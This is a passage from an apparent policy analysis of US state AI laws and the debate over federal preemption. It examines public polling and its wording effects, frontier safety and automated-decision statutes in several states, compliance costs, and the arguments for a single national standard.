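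Neither poll described a federal law in much detail. Transparency requirements are a fairly modest replacement for state laws on audits or children's chatbots, and voters might respond differently to a federal law with mandatory testing and substantial penalties. For now, any claim that the public wants federal law to be a floor or a ceiling for state rules relies on the wording of one question.

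### How many people don't know

In Annenberg's February and March survey, 33 percent were not sure which level of government should lead. Only 1 percent of the same respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of that gap may come from how the questions presented the "not sure" option, but people probably also find it easier to say they want more rules than to say who should write them. Uncertainty about who should lead was highest among people who had not used AI in the past month, at 42 percent.

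In Annenberg's 2026 survey, 52 percent of respondents favored federal leadership, 15 percent wanted the states to lead, and 33 percent were unsure. The survey's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, reported the 52 percent but not the 33 percent, so a reader could easily assume that everyone else wanted the states to lead. Members of both parties preferred the federal government, Democrats by 57 to 15 percent and Republicans by 47 to 15, even with a Republican in the White House.

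Among people who gave an answer, the split was about 78 to 22 in favor of federal leadership. The trade group TechNet found a similar split, 71 to 29, but its respondents had no way to say they were unsure. Its figure therefore seems right about which government people prefer, but it overstates how many people have a preference, since about a third of the public may not have one.

Undecided voters matter less to the result on the moratorium. Even if all of them in the Institute for Family Studies' June poll had come to support the ten-year bar, opponents would still have led by 55 to 45 percent. The institute claimed in its November write-up that majorities across parties rejected preemption, but among Trump voters 43 percent were opposed, 25 percent were in favor and 32 percent were unsure, enough to put supporters ahead if they all came to favor it.

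### How much the wording matters

The most reliable way to measure a wording effect is to randomly give respondents different versions of a question, as TechNet's November poll did in a split-sample experiment. Of the 958 voters who read that "individual states" should not control the development of AI products for the rest of the country, 64 percent agreed and 17 percent disagreed. Another 1,020 voters read the same statement about "large states like California or Texas," and 60 percent agreed while 23 percent disagreed. The drop in agreement could be chance, but the rise in disagreement probably isn't, which suggests that naming the states made the argument a little less persuasive.

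TechNet also asked its main question twice in each survey, before and after a series of questions that mostly made the case for national rules, including several about startups struggling with fifty sets of laws and about China getting ahead. Support for a national policy rose from 71 to 76 percent in June and from 71 to 75 percent in November. Such a small change after so much persuasion suggests that the preference for national policy is fairly stable. TechNet promoted the higher number, and its chief executive cited the 76 percent when urging Congress to adopt a national framework (Moore, 2025). Even the 71 percent is not a neutral baseline, because respondents had already answered questions about losing to China and the importance of a national standard.

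Common Sense Media's poll shows how far wording can move the result in the other direction. Asked a fairly plain question about putting the ten-year bar in the budget bill, 59 percent were opposed. When told that a ban on state regulation could roll back protections for children, 70 percent said Congress should not impose one. And 81 percent agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." Among Republicans, the figures were 50, 68 and 78 percent. The poll asked the same people different questions rather than running a split-sample experiment, but the 28-point range among Republicans is a good reason to use the 59 percent figure and ignore the 81.

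Mentioning a party may also affect poll answers. In Demand Progress's poll, 30 percent of Democrats initially said that states should not be allowed to make their own AI laws. After the pollster told Democrats that Donald Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, only 14 percent wanted Democratic leaders to support it. The two questions were not identical, so the drop is only suggestive evidence of a party effect.

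YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) may be the most useful check on the advocacy groups' polls. YouGov put the question to 14,928 adults on November 26, 2025, and the five answers drew 30, 20, 19, 17 and 14 percent. No two answers total more than half, so neither side had a majority, even with strong and mild views combined. In a poll for the Institute for Family Studies the same month, YouGov had found 57 percent opposed to preemption. That poll covered voters rather than all adults, and its question mentioned a military spending bill. Some opponents may have disliked putting AI policy in a defense bill more than preemption itself.

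Advocates tend to drop such details. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, listed the defense bill result under a heading that Americans overwhelmingly oppose federal preemption. TechNet wrote in its November summary that voters agreed state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the wording in the question was "*national* security standards," which few people would expect local governments to set.

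Local polls need the same caution. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported polling from the districts of two House members working on a preemption bill, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. In Obernolte's district, 56 percent opposed efforts to "weaken" California's laws on catastrophic risk, and in Trahan's, 63 percent opposed weakening existing laws of that kind. Few people would say they want weaker laws against catastrophe, so 56 percent opposition is, if anything, a bit low for a question worded this way.

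In a Massachusetts poll, most voters wanted their state to lead on AI safety standards rather than wait for other states or the federal government, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). The poll framed the choice as acting or waiting, so someone could give that answer and still tell Annenberg that the federal government should take the lead.

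### An experiment with candidates

Toscano and Stone tested whether supporting preemption would lose a politician votes. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. They chose the party and policy at random, then asked whether the candidate's position made the respondent more or less likely to vote for them.

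Nationally, Republican-aligned voters were close to neutral about candidates who supported preemption, but their views varied by state. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they were less likely to support Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, while in the states where he did worst, they were more likely to. One plausible reason is that Republicans in Tennessee expect to like their state's AI laws and Republicans in California do not, though the experiment did not test motives.

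Toscano and Stone advise treating people's predictions of their own votes with caution. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but someone who has just read a single fact about a candidate won't necessarily choose as they would in November, when they also know the candidate's party, record and other views.

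## What state AI laws require

Preemption would displace less law than one would expect from the number of state AI bills. State legislators now introduce more than a thousand a year, but only about one in eight of the 2025 bills passed, and most state AI laws put no duties on AI companies. Several of the most important laws that do bind companies will not take effect until 2027 or 2028.

### How many laws there are

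By March 20, 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures had recorded more than 800 AI bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Later, when most sessions were winding down, a survey by Engine, which lobbies for startups, put the total at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*).

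Far fewer bills became law. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. California had not yet enacted any, and its governor signed a large batch in September, so the year's total will be higher.

| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | – |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Nearly 100 |
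| 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| 2026 | Over 1,500 (Engine) | 109 by July 1 (Brennen) |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from MultiState, which tracks state legislation, partly through its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Other trackers define "AI law" differently. For 2025, Brennen counted 159 laws, while Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, counted roughly 100 in 38 states. Just Security's total is also roughly 100, but Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that many in 2025 alone, so the number of state AI laws on the books is probably well above 100.

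Far more bills are introduced than become law, mainly because most bills on any subject die in committee. Trackers can also count one proposal more than once, since legislators often file the same text in both chambers. The law firm Steptoe's tracker (2026), for example, lists New York's RAISE Act under separate Assembly and Senate bill numbers, and the law that amended it under two more.

Most enacted state AI laws impose no mandate on developers or deployers, and instead do things like set up study committees or write guidelines for school curricula, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, reported that only 26 of the 136 laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. Those 26 laws were about 2 percent of the bills introduced that year.

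### Safety rules for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same text to address catastrophic risks from frontier models. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers," the handful of companies that train a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains what level of catastrophic risk would make the company act, how it reduces that risk, how it protects its models from theft, and who inside the company makes these decisions. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by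 the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, sets out most of the differences in the table below.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
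| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |

California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger. In Illinois, reports go to the attorney general and the state emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026). The attorneys general of California and New York enforce their states' laws by suing for civil penalties.

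SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans but sets no standard for the plans' quality. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

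Illinois tries to make these promises more reliable by requiring audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The audits could still be weak because, as Bullock explains, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the law requires only "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence," and no Illinois agency has explicit power to write more detailed rules. Auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A developer whose framework promises very little could presumably also pass an audit easily.

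OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar bills elsewhere. According to Engine, the company called this "reverse federalism," because companies across the country tend to adopt whatever rules a few big states agree on. Illinois also reserved AI regulation to the state, preempting city and county rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

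Other states have taken smaller steps. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which independent verification organizations assess the safety of AI systems. It starts on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Virginia decided to study the idea. Connecticut copied only the protection for frontier developers' employees who report dangers.

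### Automated decisions and the end of Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state AI statute, but it never took effect. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's likely effects and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general.

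When Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, he complained that it created a "complex compliance regime." After industry opposition, a postponement and a federal lawsuit, he signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains how the new law works.

It applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about someone, for example by ranking job applicants. The output must affect the result and be more than a trivial factor. The deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the software's role in it. The person can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The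 reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to the software.

Developers must give deployers documentation of the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and violations are treated as unfair or deceptive trade practices. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, companies generally get 60 days to fix it before the state can act. Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health-privacy law are largely exempt.

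Colorado's 2024 act tried to prevent discrimination by requiring deployers to check their software for it, and the new law dropped that requirement. A rejected applicant can now learn that software played a part and ask a person to review the decision, but can't see whether the software rejects people over 50 at twice the rate of everyone else, because that requires comparing many decisions. Discrimination is still illegal under older civil rights laws, and the new law requires courts to divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault. But victims will usually have to find the pattern themselves, after the harm. No one knows how much discrimination the 2024 duties would have prevented, since no company ever had to follow them.

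SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 to fill in the details and must adopt some of them by that date.

Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination have also fared poorly in other states, and Brennen describes their "near total collapse" in 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1018 partly because its requirements overlapped with existing regulations, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. The New York Senate, however, passed a Colorado-style bill that includes independent audits and sent it to the Assembly in June.

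Legislators have instead written rules for particular industries. Brennen counted at least six new laws in 2026 on how health insurers use AI. Colorado now requires a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends that an insurer deny coverage. In September, California went further for medicine, adopting a duty close to the one Colorado dropped. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, says that developers of tools that help doctors decide on treatment must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias.

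California also passed workplace laws. Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that labor unions had pushed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). SB 947 probably has the widest reach. Starting July 1, 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If they rely primarily on one, they must have a human corroborate the result with other information or the underlying data, and they must give the employee written notice. The penalty is only $500 per violation, but employees can also complain to the state Labor Commissioner, and in a dispute the employer must prove it complied.

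### Texas, Utah and Connecticut

Texas took a very different approach from Colorado's. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, bans a short list of intentional abuses. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage suicide or violence, or produce child sexual abuse material. A system does not violate the law merely because it has a worse effect on one group.

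The Texas attorney general alone enforces the act and must give companies 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties then start at $10,000 for fixable violations and reach $200,000 for those that cannot be fixed. The act also created a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules. It requires few disclosures from private businesses, although health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

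Utah's AI laws mostly regulate disclosure. Under a 2024 law that the legislature narrowed the next year, a business must tell customers they are talking to AI if they clearly ask. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose this without being asked in high-risk conversations, for example when the AI gives medical advice. A company also can't avoid liability under Utah's consumer protection law by blaming its chatbot for a false statement. The state can fine violators up to $2,500 per violation. A separate 2025 law covers mental health chatbots and bars their operators from selling users' personal health information.

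Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in late May 2026, combines many smaller rules. It has 39 sections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, covering subjects from companion chatbots and social media to layoffs, with effective dates from October 2026 to January 2028. Employers that file a mass-layoff notice must say whether the layoffs are related to AI.

SB 5's rules on hiring software require disclosure but no risk assessment, and the statute does not address algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The rules cover systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027. Only the state attorney general can enforce most of the statute.

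### Chatbots, children and deepfakes

More states regulated companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, than any other use of AI in 2026. According to Brennen, legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them and enacted 14 by July, eight in states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. In 2025 only California and New York had passed such laws.

California's SB 243 has been the main model. Chatbot operators must watch for signs that a user is considering suicide and refer the user to outside help, as CalMatters (2025) reported. They must also remind users that they are talking to a machine, take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit content from children, and prompt children to take breaks. The law took effect in January 2026, and people it was meant to protect can sue if a violation injures them.

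Most of the later laws share these basic requirements. Oregon's law also lets individuals sue. Washington's requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when a user talks about self-harm, and Connecticut's SB 5 has similar rules. The main partisan disagreement is over strong age verification and parental oversight, which Republican bills are more likely to require.

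Engine also reports that Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and let people sue for $150,000 in damages. If so, Tennessee has by far the harshest chatbot law in the country. Brennen's review of the same session does not mention the Tennessee law and describes most of the new laws as building on California's and New York's.

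Laws on sexual deepfakes are even more common. MultiState found laws or legislative activity on them in all 50 states. Most of these laws target people who make or share the images, but California's AB 621 also applies to companies that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after someone has warned them about it. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours.

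### Training data and labels on AI content

California's AB 2013 applies to nearly every company that offers generative AI to the public in the state, whatever its size. Since January 2026, developers have had to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. Among other things, they must disclose where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed it.

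The training data summary that AB 2013 requires is short and general, so an author could not use it to find out whether a particular book was included. The law contains no penalty of its own, which leaves enforcement to California's general unfair competition law. A federal court declined a major developer's request to block the statute.

The California AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer a free tool for detecting content made with their systems and to embed hidden markers in that content. It took effect on August 2, 2026, after a delay. In September, California strengthened the act and prohibited people from deleting digital watermarks.

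### One hiring tool in Colorado, Texas and California

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A large employer with offices in all three states receives 1,000 applications, interviews the 50 highest-scoring applicants, and rejects the other 950 without anyone reading their applications. What would the vendor and the employer have to do in January 2027?

Colorado's law clearly covers the tool because the score decides who gets an interview. The vendor must supply documentation. The employer must give notice before using the tool, explain the decision to the 950 rejected applicants, and offer them human review where that is commercially reasonable. The employer would owe these duties even if it were a small business or a charity.

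California's new privacy rules apply to larger companies whose software "substantially replaces" human judgment, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The 950 automatic rejections meet that test, so the employer must notify applicants by the time it collects their applications and explain on request how the software arrived at their score. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a human, unless it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job and the tool does this without unlawful discrimination. The state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also apply ordinary employment discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep their records for four years. SB 947 would not apply, because it covers discipline and firing rather than hiring.

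Texas law prohibits the vendor and the employer from intentionally discriminating, but it does not require them to notify applicants, explain a rejection or offer human review.

| Duty to applicants | Colorado | California privacy rules | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Yes, a public notice is enough | Yes, by the time the employer collects the application | No |
| Explanation | Yes, within 30 days of a rejection | Yes, on request | No |
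| Human alternative | Review after a rejection, if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies | No |

Many of these duties overlap. One carefully written notice could satisfy both Colorado and California if every applicant saw it before applying. The vendor's documentation for Colorado would help the employer explain scores in California. Both states also describe a proper human reviewer similarly, as someone who understands the output, looks at other relevant information and has the power to change the decision.

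None of the duties directly contradict each other, so the employer can comply everywhere by following the strictest rule at each step. But the same change can have different legal effects in different states. If a trained recruiter reviewed all 1,000 applications and made the real decisions, the tool would fall outside California's privacy rules, although Colorado's law would still apply if the score affected the outcome.

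The states also differ on what counts as discrimination. If the software scored women lower for reasons unrelated to the job, the employer could be liable in California even if nobody intended to discriminate, while Texas's AI law would require proof of intent. The vendor would have to find the cause of the gap and change how the tool measures ability. It could not just add points to women's scores, because federal law has banned adjusting employment test scores by sex or race since 1991. Colorado's new law no longer requires such a fix, but California's exception for hiring tools gives the employer a reason to ask for one, since the employer can avoid offering opt-outs only if the tool doesn't discriminate.

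Colorado now voids any clause in a vendor's contract that makes the employer cover the cost of discrimination suits even if the vendor's own conduct caused the discrimination. A vendor that wants such a clause elsewhere would need separate terms for its Colorado customers.

Remote hiring can subject an employer to more than one state's law. Colorado's law protects anyone being considered for an opportunity in the state, wherever they live, and California's privacy rules protect California residents. If someone in Los Angeles applies for a job in Denver, the employer may have to follow both.

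## The case for a single national standard

Advocates of a single national AI standard argue that differing state laws raise costs, especially for small firms, and that large states end up governing people who cannot vote there. They also argue that competition with China requires a single national policy, and that only the federal government has the staff, legal powers and classified information needed to oversee the most capable models. This last argument is the strongest, but it supports only federal regulation of those models, which Congress could enact without overriding any state law.

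### Compliance costs

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that the cost of complying with different state laws is hardest on startups. Their employer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in startups. Every new law adds a fixed cost because a company must read it, work out whether it applies, and produce any documents it requires. This can take a company of ten people nearly as long as a company of ten thousand, and each state that writes a different law adds to the total. A large company can absorb the cost, but a startup may have no lawyer on staff, can't easily keep its product out of one state, and can't pass the cost on to customers.

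Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, use two hypothetical companies to show how fixed compliance costs hurt smaller companies more. If these costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000, a startup with $2 million in revenue goes from a 13 percent operating margin to a 7 percent loss. The margin of a company with $20 million in revenue falls only from 22 to 20 percent.

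The reasoning is sound, but the estimates of the cost are much less reliable. Groups that favor preemption circulate most of them. The App Association (2025) represents software developers. The Common Sense Institute (2025) is a Colorado think tank committed to free enterprise. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

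| Estimate | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system | The App Association | Cites an EU-funded study of European regulation |
| $344,000 in compliance costs per project | Wu and Liu | One self-driving company's average, with examples from China, Europe and Japan |
| 40,000 Colorado jobs lost in 2030 | Common Sense Institute | Assumes that Colorado's 2024 AI Act raises costs by 1% in six industries |
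| 30,359 Colorado jobs lost in 2030 | Common Sense Institute | Assumes that the act cuts the tech sector's contribution to growth by 40% |
| Up to 713,000 US jobs lost by 2030 | Crenshaw and Richards | Applies the Colorado model to the whole country |
| $600 billion gained by the federal government through 2035 | CCIA | Credits preemption with AI's entire projected boost to GDP, plus cheaper contractors |

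The main problem with these figures is that they measure the cost of having rules, not the cost of having different rules in different states. The 17 percent figure matches a forecast, cited by Wu and Liu, that the EU's AI Act would cost €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop. The AI Act is a single law for the whole EU, and an American law with the same requirements would presumably cost about as much. The Chamber's national figure is likewise based on Colorado's rules applying nationwide, which would be a single standard. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study in which small companies' profits fell 12 percent after Europe's privacy law and large companies' fell less than 5 percent, but that was also one law for all of Europe. This evidence supports the case for fewer rules, but does little to support moving the same rules to the federal level.

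The Common Sense Institute took its 40 percent figure from research on Europe, where the average venture capital deal raised 39.6 percent less after the privacy law. The institute first applied that drop to venture investment in Colorado and estimated a loss of 764 jobs. It then applied roughly the same percentage to the technology sector's whole contribution to growth, which made the estimated loss about forty times as large. *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two leading advocates of preemption, cites the larger figure as an independent forecast.

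Crenshaw and Richards say the institute "projects" a 1 percent fall in productivity, but the institute had assumed a 1 percent rise in costs. CCIA took a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and attributed the whole gain to preemption. That attribution would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws stayed in force. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) credits the startup calculation to "Harvard Kennedy School researchers," but Wu and Liu run PerceptIn, the self-driving company in their paper. The Harvard connection appears to be an article in the school's HKS Student Review.

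California's official estimate is more useful because it counts hours of work. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that economists working for the state expected each business to need 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time to start complying with the rules on automated decisions. That would cost about $22,000 to $33,000, with costs in later years at 15 to 30 percent of that amount. Rinehart suspects that such estimates are too low, partly because chatbots acting as compliance officers mostly gave higher ones. A 2018 federal review of official paperwork estimates found that some were much too high and others much too low.

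Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only one state's rules. The case for preemption depends on the added cost of complying with a second, slightly different set, which none of these studies measures.

Complying with many state AI laws can be expensive even though the laws rarely contradict each other outright. An employer that uses hiring software in Colorado, Texas and California can comply in all three by following the strictest rule at each step. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, examined 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, and found that only 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers. Thierer (2025), in testimony at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, pointed to the many definitions of terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision." A company may have to pay a lawyer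 to analyze the same product under each definition, even if the answer is the same each time.

Some of the most disputed laws exempt small firms. According to Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's site, the Illinois audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Colorado's new law on automated decisions and California's AB 2013 have no such limit. Engine says Tennessee's chatbot law would let courts order a company to shut down or retrain an offending model. The cost argument is much stronger against the Colorado, California and Tennessee laws, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave most of them in place and mainly relieve the largest developers of state safety rules.

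### Large states and people who cannot vote there

Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, objects to state AI laws for a reason that has little to do with paperwork. Frazier's testimony at the *AI at a Crossroads* hearing (2025) makes roughly this argument:

1. The states are equal, and each state's authority ends at its border.
2. People should have a say in choosing the legislators who govern them.
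3. Training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of money, so a company cannot train a different model for each state.
4. If a large state regulates training, companies will build one model that meets its rules, and the whole country will use that model.
5. The legislature in Sacramento will therefore decide what AI Texans can use, and Texans can't vote it out.

Thierer adds that no state can try lighter rules if companies follow California's everywhere, which undercuts the usual argument that states serve as laboratories for policy. Some supporters of state laws are happy to set national policy this way. In the R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states*, Frazier and Thierer quote New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, boasting that the RAISE Act sets the "national standard."

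The constitutional version of this argument faces an obstacle in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, where the Supreme Court held that companies selling across the country "must normally comply with the laws of those various States" (excerpted in Reason, 2023). Even American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo that favors limits on state AI laws, accepts that a law's practical effects in other states are not enough to void it.

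Frazier answers that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but training a model to meet one state's requirements changes it for all its users. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* replies that online companies can now detect users' locations and adjust their services to match, and that AI companies already customize products for different jurisdictions. Both points seem right, since a company can show a warning only to users in Utah but can't retrain a frontier model for them.

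So the argument applies to laws that change how companies train their models, and few state laws clearly do that. The California, New York and Illinois safety laws mostly require disclosures, so a developer could comply without changing its model, though an Illinois audit might lead it to make changes. Tennessee's law making it a felony to train AI to provide emotional support is a better example of what worries Frazier, and Tennessee is neither especially large nor a blue state.

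Whatever the courts decide, Congress can treat these out-of-state effects as a reason to act. Texans have some say over California's AI laws because they elect members of Congress, who can override those laws. Frazier would reply that Congress's failure to act is not consent, which is fair given how rarely it passes laws on technology. But weak regulation also affects people in other states. If Texas allowed a developer to release a dangerous model, someone could use it against a hospital in California, and Californians can't vote in Texas. Out-of-state effects are a good reason to want a national rule, but they don't determine how strict it should be.

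### National security and China

The argument about China starts from the premises that AI will largely determine which countries have military and economic power, that China is trying to overtake the United States, and that differing state laws slow American developers down. Thierer concludes that a patchwork would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race. Frazier warns that adversaries could exploit gaps between state policies, and supports a moratorium to give federal agencies "breathing room" to develop a national framework.

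The weakest premise is that state laws slow developers down. Gabriel Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, points out that the laws that draw the most complaints, such as California's SB 53, apply to a few extremely rich companies, for which compliance costs are a "rounding error." Publishing a safety plan seems unlikely to make one of them lose the lead over China. Supporters of preemption could answer that they worry less about SB 53 than about the hundreds of bills still pending, some of which would be far more demanding. That worry is reasonable, though only about one bill in eight became law in 2025.

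The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, makes a narrower argument that California's AB 2013 may force developers to reveal trade secrets or security-sensitive details, and that China could cite the law to justify similar demands. The summaries AB 2013 requires are short and general, so this danger looks small for now. A state law that required much more detailed disclosures could create a real security problem.

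Frazier's most serious security concern is biological weapons, which AI has made easier to develop. Defending against them is a national task. That is a good reason for federal safety rules but a poor one for a moratorium, which could remove state safety rules before any federal ones existed.

Bullock recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a frontier model, because of concerns about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. No state law requires anything so abrupt. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and that Anthropic got no due process.

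### Federal expertise, rulemaking and secret information

Bullock argues that Congress should create a proper system for overseeing frontier models, on the following grounds:

1. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country may need demanding regulation.
3. Almost all of that work will fall to the federal government, which has far more money and expertise than any state and is responsible for national security.
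4. Agencies can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
5. Congress should therefore start building it now.

The difference in capacity matters most for rulemaking, which lets an agency fill in the details of a statute. Illinois gave no state agency explicit power to tighten the vague standards in its audit law. The *Great American AI Act*, an earlier draft bill from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, would have let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license auditors, revoke their licenses and write rules on conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for published safety plans, so that a few pages of generalities would not have been enough to comply. New York's financial regulator has some rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that it could regulate California software companies as rigorously as a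 federal agency could.

Thierer adds that state officials lack access to classified intelligence, which could matter a lot in testing. An agency that knows which weapon a hostile group is trying to build can check whether a model would help with that weapon. Without that intelligence, a state auditor has to guess which weapons to test for.

A federal agency with the capacity to regulate AI might not use it. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Department might not make AI safety a priority, since its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of such concerns. Bullock thinks it might still be worth putting a legal framework in place, because officials could use its powers once they took the danger seriously. That seems right, but it weakens the case for removing state laws, because state rules are most valuable in the first few years, when the federal agency may do little.

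None of Bullock's five premises is that state laws would hinder the federal center. The center could license auditors and test models against classified threats while California went on collecting safety plans. To argue from federal capacity to preemption, an advocate needs another premise, such as that two sets of audits would waste scarce experts' time. Even then, Congress could require states to accept the federal audit in place of their own, which would preempt much less than a ban on state rules.

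A more practical premise is that Congress won't pass a federal law without preemption. Rep. Jay Obernolte accepted new federal oversight in the draft bill in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock considers the bill's federal safety framework the best yet proposed, but thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written. Courts would probably read the clause to cover much more than the three frontier safety laws. It would also block new state laws from 2027 through 2029, when models will be more capable and their risks harder to deny. Bullock would accept a narrower trade, in which federal audits, transparency rules and incident reporting replaced only their state equivalents. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes state safety laws as temporary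 measures that a comparable federal law could preempt.

### A light national rule or a strict one

People who call for one national standard often disagree about what it should contain. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) supports temporary preemption while Congress works toward a lasting national approach. Its signers include the Abundance Institute and the Alliance for the Future, which both favor light regulation. Thierer wants Congress to bar states from regulating frontier models or requiring bias audits, and to rely mostly on existing laws against discrimination and fraud. Under this plan, new federal transparency or liability rules would be optional, and states would keep control over how their own police and schools use AI.

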